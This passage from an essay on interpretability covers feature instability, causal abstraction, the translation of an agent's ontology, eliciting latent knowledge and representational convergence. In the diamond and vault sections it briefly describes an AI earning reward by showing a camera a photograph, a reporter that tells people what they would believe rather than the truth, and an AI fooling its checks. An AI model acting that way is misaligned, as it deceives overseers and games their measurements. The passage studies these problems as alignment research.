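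### What the later studies found

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 elements, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each element reappeared in other training runs. About 52 percent had a close match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent had one in at most 5 percent. Removing stable elements damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable elements were more often about surface details, such as a particular string of letters.

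They also found that the unstable elements differed from run to run but lay in much the same region of the space of activations. We would expect this if the runs had found the same plane but drawn different axes on it. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run. An element from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much more consistent across runs. They caution that the instability of real features may have other causes too.

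In another test, they replaced GPT-2 with a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of the stable elements disappeared. Yet automatically written descriptions of the elements could still score well at predicting when they would be active. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a network has a concept, and reproducibility is better evidence.

Nelson and colleagues ask when reproducibility is guaranteed. They first prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because there are dictionaries for which two autoencoders can approximate the activations equally well while using different elements for the same vector. They then prove that two autoencoders will nearly agree about both the dictionary and the coefficients, apart from the order and sign of the elements, if four conditions hold:

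1. Both approximate the activations closely.
2. Elements that are active in the same vector, or in any two vectors taken together, are nearly at right angles to one another.
3. The elements occur in sufficiently varied combinations.
4. The coefficients within each combination vary enough.

In one test on artificial data, a version designed to meet these conditions raised the average similarity between matched elements from 0.61 to over 0.99, where 1 means identical. On Pythia-160M, the same version scored 0.80, slightly below a standard autoencoder's 0.81. A simpler change, allowing negative coefficients, reached 0.87.

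In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) work out the best coefficients for each vector separately, instead of estimating them all in a single step as a standard autoencoder does. Their method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings. On real vision and language models, its agreement across runs was higher than the average of six earlier methods, by 17.6 percent for dictionaries and 35.9 percent for coefficients.

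Choi and colleagues also found that, on artificial data generated from a true dictionary, methods whose runs agreed with one another usually came closer to that dictionary. That is a good reason to want agreement, but agreement alone doesn't show that a method has found the network's features. A program that repeatedly picked the direction in which the activations vary most, at right angles to those already picked, would normally give the same answer every time, whether or not the network used those directions. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues doesn't assume that real activations have a true dictionary, and its conclusion is only that the autoencoders will agree.

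### Causal abstraction

Sparsity describes how activations are distributed but doesn't show what the network does with them. Causal abstraction addresses that question by testing whether a simple algorithm describes the network's internal workings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a task in which a network receives four items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for A A B B and no for A A B C.

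One algorithm for this task first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, we can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a map that says which part of the activation vector stands for "the left pair matches".
2. Run the network on a base input, such as A A B C, and on a source input, such as A B D D. The correct answer to both is no.
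3. In the algorithm, keep the base input but replace the result for the left pair with the result from the source. Neither pair now matches, so the algorithm's answer changes to yes.
4. In the network, keep the base input but replace the chosen part of the activation vector with the same part from the source run, and let the later layers finish.
5. Check whether the network also says yes.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate how often the network and the algorithm agree.

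The result is the interchange-intervention accuracy. A high score is more impressive than Putnam's match between a rock and an automaton, because the network has to do what the algorithm predicts in states it would never have reached by itself. In the example, neither input alone would have produced a yes.

But the test doesn't determine which axes to choose. Suppose the rectangle network computes the perimeter by adding its two activations and doubling the sum. The base rectangle is 5 by 3, and the source rectangle is 9 by 1.

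| What we replace | New activation vector | The algorithm's prediction | The network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height: 5 becomes 9 | (9, 3) | 2 × (9 + 3) = 24 | 24 |
| Sum: 8 becomes 10, and the difference stays at 2 | (6, 4) | 2 × 10 = 20 | 20 |

An algorithm that uses height and width passes, and so does one that uses the sum. The second has an advantage for the perimeter because it can ignore the difference between height and width, which doesn't affect the perimeter. Neither algorithm has that advantage when the network calculates area.

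### One network, thousands of explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations can pass the usual tests. Counting them required networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two middle layers of three neurons each and one output.

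They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that include a path from input to output. For each possible circuit, they removed the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

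Such numbers are possible partly because a neuron can have more than two levels of activation, like the gate with three ranges of voltage. What the neuron computes then depends on where we divide those levels.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. We can also check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers used causal abstraction to test two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect accuracy. Each algorithm passed in more than one place, so the test didn't determine which algorithm the network was running or where.

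They repeated the search with other small networks and logic gates. As the middle layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of these explanations may not conflict. A circuit that can compute XOR in isolation may not be the part that computes it in the full network. If we find one algorithm in two places, the network may run it twice. But this doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both pass the intervention tests. We could treat both as partial descriptions of a fuller algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, but the only explanation that passes may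 be as complicated as the network itself.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large networks. When the researchers trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons available for each gate. But the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

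### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction needs a map between the activation vector and the algorithm's variables, and the result depends on which maps we allow. Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds. The strictest assigns each variable its own neurons. A linear map can also turn the axes, as we did when we replaced height and width with their sum and difference. A non-linear map can bend the space of activations in complicated ways, but it must be reversible.

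They prove that if we allow any reversible map, then any algorithm for a task will pass the test on any network that solves the task. The proof makes a few other assumptions, mainly that each layer gives different inputs different activation vectors and that, for every possible output, each layer has a vector that produces it. Roughly, this is because the activation vector then identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input. When the test replaces part of a vector, the map can supply a new vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, just as the translation was working out the chess moves when a waterfall seemed to play chess.

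Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. With non-linear maps, a network with random weights scored over 80 percent on the task with two pairs of items, though it had never learned it. They also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm tracks the order of the names. Models with random weights reached 100 percent, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

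The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. These are much less able to memorize a list of inputs and answers, and they gave more believable results. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model represents the order of the names linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Other researchers have found evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly, which linear maps could miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may have learned part of it too.

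Testing the map on new inputs is a better safeguard, because it doesn't require us to decide in advance how a network stores information. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned something about particular names, not how the model handles names in general. This test rules out some explanations regardless of the researcher's preferences, but more than one can pass it. For example, height and width describe every new rectangle, and so do their sum and difference.

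### What a successful intervention shows

Researchers can often change what a model does by changing its activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which researchers added a suitable vector to a model's activations and made it refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. This is hard to explain if claims about what is inside the model are only stories researchers tell.

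Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that such research can support. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, information about refusal is available there, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations have a causal effect on refusal, at least for the kinds of request tested. This doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will have the same effect on new requests. The third kind of claim, about what the model would have done on a particular occasion if its activations had been different, needs even stronger evidence.

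Joshi and colleagues say that what we can learn about a system depends on how we can interact with it. Two iron filings, one of them magnetized, look and weigh the same, and we can tell them apart only with a magnet. Without one, the evidence leaves a class of hypotheses that we can't distinguish. They cite Quine's work on translation for the same point about language.

One identifiability result they discuss shows how better data can shrink that class. The method uses pairs of texts that differ in a few respects, such as sentiment or topic. Under the theorem's assumptions, it recovers whatever varies between the texts, up to the order and scale of the features. It can't separate sentiment from topic unless one sometimes changes without the other in the data. But a researcher who has never thought of a distinction is unlikely to collect pairs that reveal it.

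### Is there no fact, or are the tests too weak?

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still discusses unstable features and doubts about identifiability among the problems facing sparse autoencoders. These problems could mean that a network has no features until somebody chooses how to divide it up, or that researchers haven't yet found a good enough way to look for them.

Autoencoders differ at least partly because the method is weak. The language model stays the same when a researcher starts the autoencoder from different random numbers, and newer methods give more consistent results. Much of the remaining difference may be in the choice of axes within a region that all the runs identify. That region is a fact about the network, whichever axes we use to describe it.

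The XOR network is a harder case because Méloux and colleagues knew every weight and could calculate every activation, and thousands of explanations still passed. More evidence about the network wouldn't help, so anyone who thinks only one explanation is correct has to propose a stricter standard. They also need a reason for that standard besides the fact that it leaves only one explanation. Testing explanations on new inputs is justified because we want to use them to predict what the network will do. Preferring the smallest circuit is harder to justify, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

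Williams and colleagues question whether we should expect one way of dividing a network to be best. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these divisions is the only correct one. Similarly, the best way to divide a model depends on whether we want, say, to control it or to detect deception. This is a good reply to the worry that a large dictionary splits one feature of a small dictionary into three, since coarse and fine descriptions can both be right. It helps less with the XOR network, where the rival algorithms have the same purpose and level of detail.

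So the results give some support to the middle reading of the theory-relativity thesis, that several schemes are equally correct and nothing selects one. They don't establish the strong reading, that there is no fact apart from a scheme. Height and width convert into sum and difference by a formula, like Celsius into Fahrenheit, and both pairs describe the same rectangular shape. AND and OR don't convert into each other, but when a neuron can count as either, both descriptions follow from its levels of activation, as they did from the gate's voltages.

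The discussion so far concerns vehicles, and even if every autoencoder found the same dictionary, we would still have to say what its elements represent. Paulo and Belrose found an element active at percent signs in both dictionaries they compared. It might represent the sign or the idea of a proportion, and if the texts always express proportions with percent signs, both descriptions predict its activity equally well. We could test it on a phrase such as "one in five". If the element is inactive, it responds to the sign. Whether it therefore represents the sign depends on whether a state's content comes from what causes it or from what the rest of the system uses it for. Neander and Millikan disagreed about this in the case of the frog.

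## Translating between an agent's concepts and ours

Even if researchers agreed on which units to look for inside an AI system and knew how the system used them, they would still have to match those units with human concepts. Writers on AI use "ontology" for the set of states and entities an agent uses to model the world, and a system that has learned its own model may have an ontology quite unlike ours. This difference matters in practice because an agent has to use its own ontology to pursue goals that people state in theirs.

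### An agent that makes diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website about making AI systems do what people intend, illustrates the difficulty with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Unlike happiness or fairness, the amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, which is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with four other carbon atoms.

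Suppose the agent's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the agent's model, each atom has an element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers can then write the goal as a rule that counts the atoms numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four atoms, all numbered 6.

Later, experiments show that atoms have parts. We expect a sensible agent to decide that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and to go on making diamonds. But the rule doesn't require this. If the agent switches to a model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, there are no items of type 6 to count, so the total is zero whatever the agent does.

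Arbital also describes an agent that can't switch, because it considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's sensors. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and its behavior in our world would be hard to predict.

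In both stories, people don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. But even if they did, they might not know where the agent's model represents diamonds. Suppose an agent has learned to predict the images from its webcam. We understand its predictions, because they are images. The program that produces them may contain a detailed model of the room, but we don't know how to find the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for images of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could earn the reward by holding a photograph of diamonds up to the webcam. According to Arbital, this problem is likely to arise long before any agent discovers new physics, since an agent may at any time find a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about.

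Even if we solved both problems for ordinary diamonds, there would be borderline cases. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the common form of carbon but forms the same bonds. The original rule doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon, because the original model had no neutrons. Someone who believes in natural properties might say that "carbon" always stood for having six protons, so carbon-14 is included. This answer is less promising for Arbital's other example, whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once we think of people as brains with certain parts and abilities. We could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees.

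### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc devised a procedure for translating an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model. The procedure applies to models with finitely many states. After each action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensation with some probability. The goal is a utility function, U, which gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is.

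The procedure is to look for a map, φ, from states of the new model to states of the old one. Each new state then gets the utility of the old state it maps to. If φ spreads a new state over several old ones, its utility is the average of theirs. A second map, ψ, goes from the old model to the new.

De Blanc chooses the maps so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. To predict what an action will do, we could use the new model directly. We could also translate the current state into the old model with φ, make the prediction there, and translate the result back with ψ. The two answers should agree, and so should the answers we get by going in the other direction. The models should also predict the same sensations. He measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is zero when the probabilities Q match the probabilities P and grows as Q becomes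 a worse approximation. The maps should minimize

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sum covers every action x. T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of the probabilities of each sensation. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, but his description in words doesn't, and only this version makes the sizes of the tables match.)

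In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a program ten times from random starting points, and the best map it found was this:

| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
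|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new location 5 corresponds to the old location 4, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. The agent will go to the right end, as we want. But if its goal had been to stand at the old location 3, the new utilities would have been 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would have valued the middle location about half as much as the new location 4. The designer never said anything about a middle location, just as the diamond agent's programmers never said anything about carbon-14.

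De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The program also found several solutions for the corridor, some worse than others. The method assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, which gives the two models something in common to start from.

A more basic limit is that the maps depend only on the structure of the two models. Suppose the agent could only stay put or step in a random direction, and could sense only whether it was at an end. The corridor would then have the same structure in both directions, so a map that swapped the two ends would score as well as one that didn't. An agent that used the swapped map would go to the wrong end. As with the symmetrical subway map, something outside the structure has to determine which position in the model corresponds to which place in the world.

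### Training a system to report what it represents

We wouldn't need to compare models ourselves if the system could answer questions in our language. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explained why it is hard to train a system to answer honestly, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show after any series of actions. Researchers train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

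"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims for a reporter that translates, one that finds what the predictor's model implies about the diamond and puts it into words. But training might instead produce a reporter that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and says that.

| What happens | What the cameras show | A translating reporter's answer | A person-imitating reporter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
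| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters agree on the first two rows, so training on cases like these gives no reason to prefer the one that translates. If the training data includes a case like the last row, people will label it "Yes" and training will penalize the translating reporter. Extra cameras and inspections help only until a thief, or the AI system itself, finds a way to fool those too.

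Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to favor reporters that translate, such as preferring simple reporters. This might work if the predictor's ontology is close enough to ours that translation is easy. If the two ontologies are very different, a program that translates may be longer than one that imitates a person, and a preference for simplicity would then favor the imitator.

The two reporters resemble Quine's rival translations in that both fit all the evidence from training. Unlike "rabbit" and "universe minus a rabbit", however, they give different answers about the photograph, and only one of the answers is true. The problem is therefore to find the right evidence, at least when the predictor's model has something that corresponds to the diamond. If the model contains only quantum fields, a translating reporter needs a way to identify which arrangements of fields are diamonds,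 which is the ontology identification problem again.

### A theorem about shared concepts

Translation would be easier if different learners tended to divide the world in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept is recoverable from another's.

In one thought experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, which might be the detailed states of two separate regions of gas in a container. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations. To explain why X₁ and X₂ are related, each uses a latent variable, something they don't observe directly. Alice's is temperature, while Bob's may be something we have never thought of.

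A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate it precisely from either region, and once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give us almost no help in predicting those in the other.

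Suppose that Bob's latent variable also meets the mediation condition. By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could therefore work out the temperature, even if Bob had no concept of temperature.

Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is something they have in common, since each of them determines it, so Bob's latent must determine it too. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whichever such latent he chooses. He could choose X₁ itself, because once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. He could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well.

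The theorem tolerates small errors. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always give the same result. Knowing one result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The coin's bias therefore determines the result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

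Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two weather stations each report rain or no rain, and they agree 90 percent of the time, but all four combinations of reports are possible. Anything you could work out with certainty from either report alone would have to be the same for all four combinations, and a constant can't explain why the stations usually agree.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob split what they observe in the same way, so its result still depends on a scheme of individuation. Suppose two boxes each contain a card. The cards always match in color, and each has its own random number. If X₁ is everything about the left card and X₂ is everything about the right card, color is a natural latent. But if we divide the same facts so that X₁ is the shared color and X₂ is the pair of numbers, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Color then fails the redundancy condition, and the only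 natural latent is a trivial one that never varies. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observations as separate in space or time. The theorem doesn't justify that choice, though a realist could defend it on the grounds that physical influences travel through space and time.

Still, the result is encouraging for the diamond agent. We can identify the material from any small piece of a diamond, and once we know the material, we can probably learn little about the fine details of one piece from those of another. If so, any model that fully explains what the pieces have in common contains the information that they are diamond, whether it describes them in terms of atoms or fields. The theorem guarantees that a function from the agent's latent to ours exists, but not that we can find it or compute it in a reasonable time. Training might therefore never produce a translating reporter, even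 if one exists.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Whether real learners converge is an empirical question. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

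Their main test used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each image, they listed the ten others whose activation vectors were closest to its own, and they did the same for its caption. The score is the average fraction of neighbors that the two lists share. It doesn't depend on choosing between axes such as height and width or sum and difference, because rotating the axes doesn't change which vectors are close together. Better language models got higher scores, but the scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one pair of models in this setup, or about 1.4 shared neighbors out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

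In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer activation vectors produce more accidental similarity, and more layers create more chances of a lucky match when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced.

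Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes the similarities between all pairs of items into account. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

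Koepke and colleagues questioned whether vision and language models agree even on which items are neighbors. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for the same vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so these are its neighbors in both models. In a large one, its neighbors in the vision model can be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. The score stayed steady when the number of neighbors was kept at 1 percent of the collection. This suggests that the models share broad categories but organize the members of each category differently. Longer captions raised the score only up to about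 100 to 250 words.

These disagreements are partly about how strict a test should be. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer in a huge collection than in a small one, so the same score tests finer distinctions in the larger collection. They also found that the upward trend in corrected CKA survived when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, so whether networks converge on overall structure is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that networks agree on large-scale structure, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared simply joined an item to its nearest neighbor.

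Researchers also disagreed over whether the trend had stopped. Koepke and colleagues found that, among newer language models, those that scored higher on reasoning tests were no longer closer to vision models. In November 2026, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same type.

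*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that we can translate between networks. For each word, the researchers found the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. These vectors had roughly the same arrangement in vision and language models, apart from a rotation. The researchers then took a word's vector from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model changed its report of what was in that region. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the translated vector had the right effect. But the result doesn't show that images alone would lead a network to these concepts, because the second model had also learned from text, and the image classifiers in the study had learned to sort pictures into classes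 that people had chosen.

### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Two networks can have similar activations and still process them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple test could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently.

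In March 2026, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed a way to test whether two networks solve a task by the same procedure without first working out what the procedure is:

1. In each network, find the components that don't affect its performance on the task, and alter them to make variants. These should still follow the original procedure.
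2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the network's activations into those of a variant, and how well one can turn them into those of the other network.
3. Record which of the two is closer, and repeat with many variants of both networks.

If the networks follow the same procedure, the variant should be closer about half the time, and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

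Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Earlier researchers had found that the families use different circuits for this task. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

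This result matters for the theory-relativity thesis because it suggests that two systems can share an interpretation whether or not anyone has chosen words for it. But someone still has to choose which components belong to the circuit, and many circuits can pass the usual tests. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a level of detail, because they found that leaving it out leads to absurd results. Two networks might therefore count as equivalent when described coarsely but not finely. The comparison also gives us no human concepts unless we already understand one of the networks.

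### What agreement between learners would show

If networks do end up with the same scheme, a realist would naturally explain this by saying that the world has its own divisions and the networks have found them. If that is right, it would count against premise 3, the claim that nothing selects one scheme. But the networks might also share a scheme because people build them in similar ways and train them on similar data.

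Usama and Chang found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so its similarity to others must come from its design and from the text they all receive. They used uncorrected CKA, which gives inflated scores for wide networks, but neighbor overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models of one design with a fourth of a different design. By CKA, the three were more like one another than any of them was like the fourth, though neighbor overlap didn't separate the three from the fourth.

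The design of the networks can't easily explain why a vision model puts two pictures close together when a language model puts their captions close together. Shuffling the captions removes the match but leaves both designs unchanged. Shared data is the more serious alternative. People wrote the captions and chose what to photograph, so two networks that learn from human records may agree because those records reflect human interests. Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every animal lives in its own perceptual world. A bat's consists of echoes, and a tick's largely of differences in warmth. A network that learned from records made by bats might group things in ways that no human caption mentions.

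*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which the world would explain why different networks learn similar representations. Its theorem concerns networks that learn from pairs of related inputs, such as two pieces of text about one scene. If images and text are both renderings of one world, and the pairs in each medium relate the same states of that world, a network trained on images and one trained on text will learn the same representation up to a rotation. But someone has to choose the pairs, and that choice influences which differences the networks ignore. The experiments also suggest that alignment depends heavily on the training method, and not on capability alone. A text network with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained on such pairs, reached an alignment score of 0.184 with vision models, while a language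 model more than 600 times as large reached only 0.154.

The evidence for a shared scheme is strongest for broad categories and for networks that learn from human data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says there is still no consensus about what the networks are converging to. A better test would use learners with different sensors and tasks, and data that people hadn't selected. If these learners also grouped things alike, it would be much harder to attribute the agreement to human influence.

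Even then, we wouldn't know what the shared states represent. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that measures of alignment don't address Fodor's disjunction problem. These measures show that two systems organize their inputs similarly, but many things covary with a state, and the measures don't show which of them the state is about. The states that respond to flies might match perfectly across a thousand species of frog, whether they all represented flies, food or small dark moving things. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the system does with such states, as Millikan and Shea proposed for frogs.
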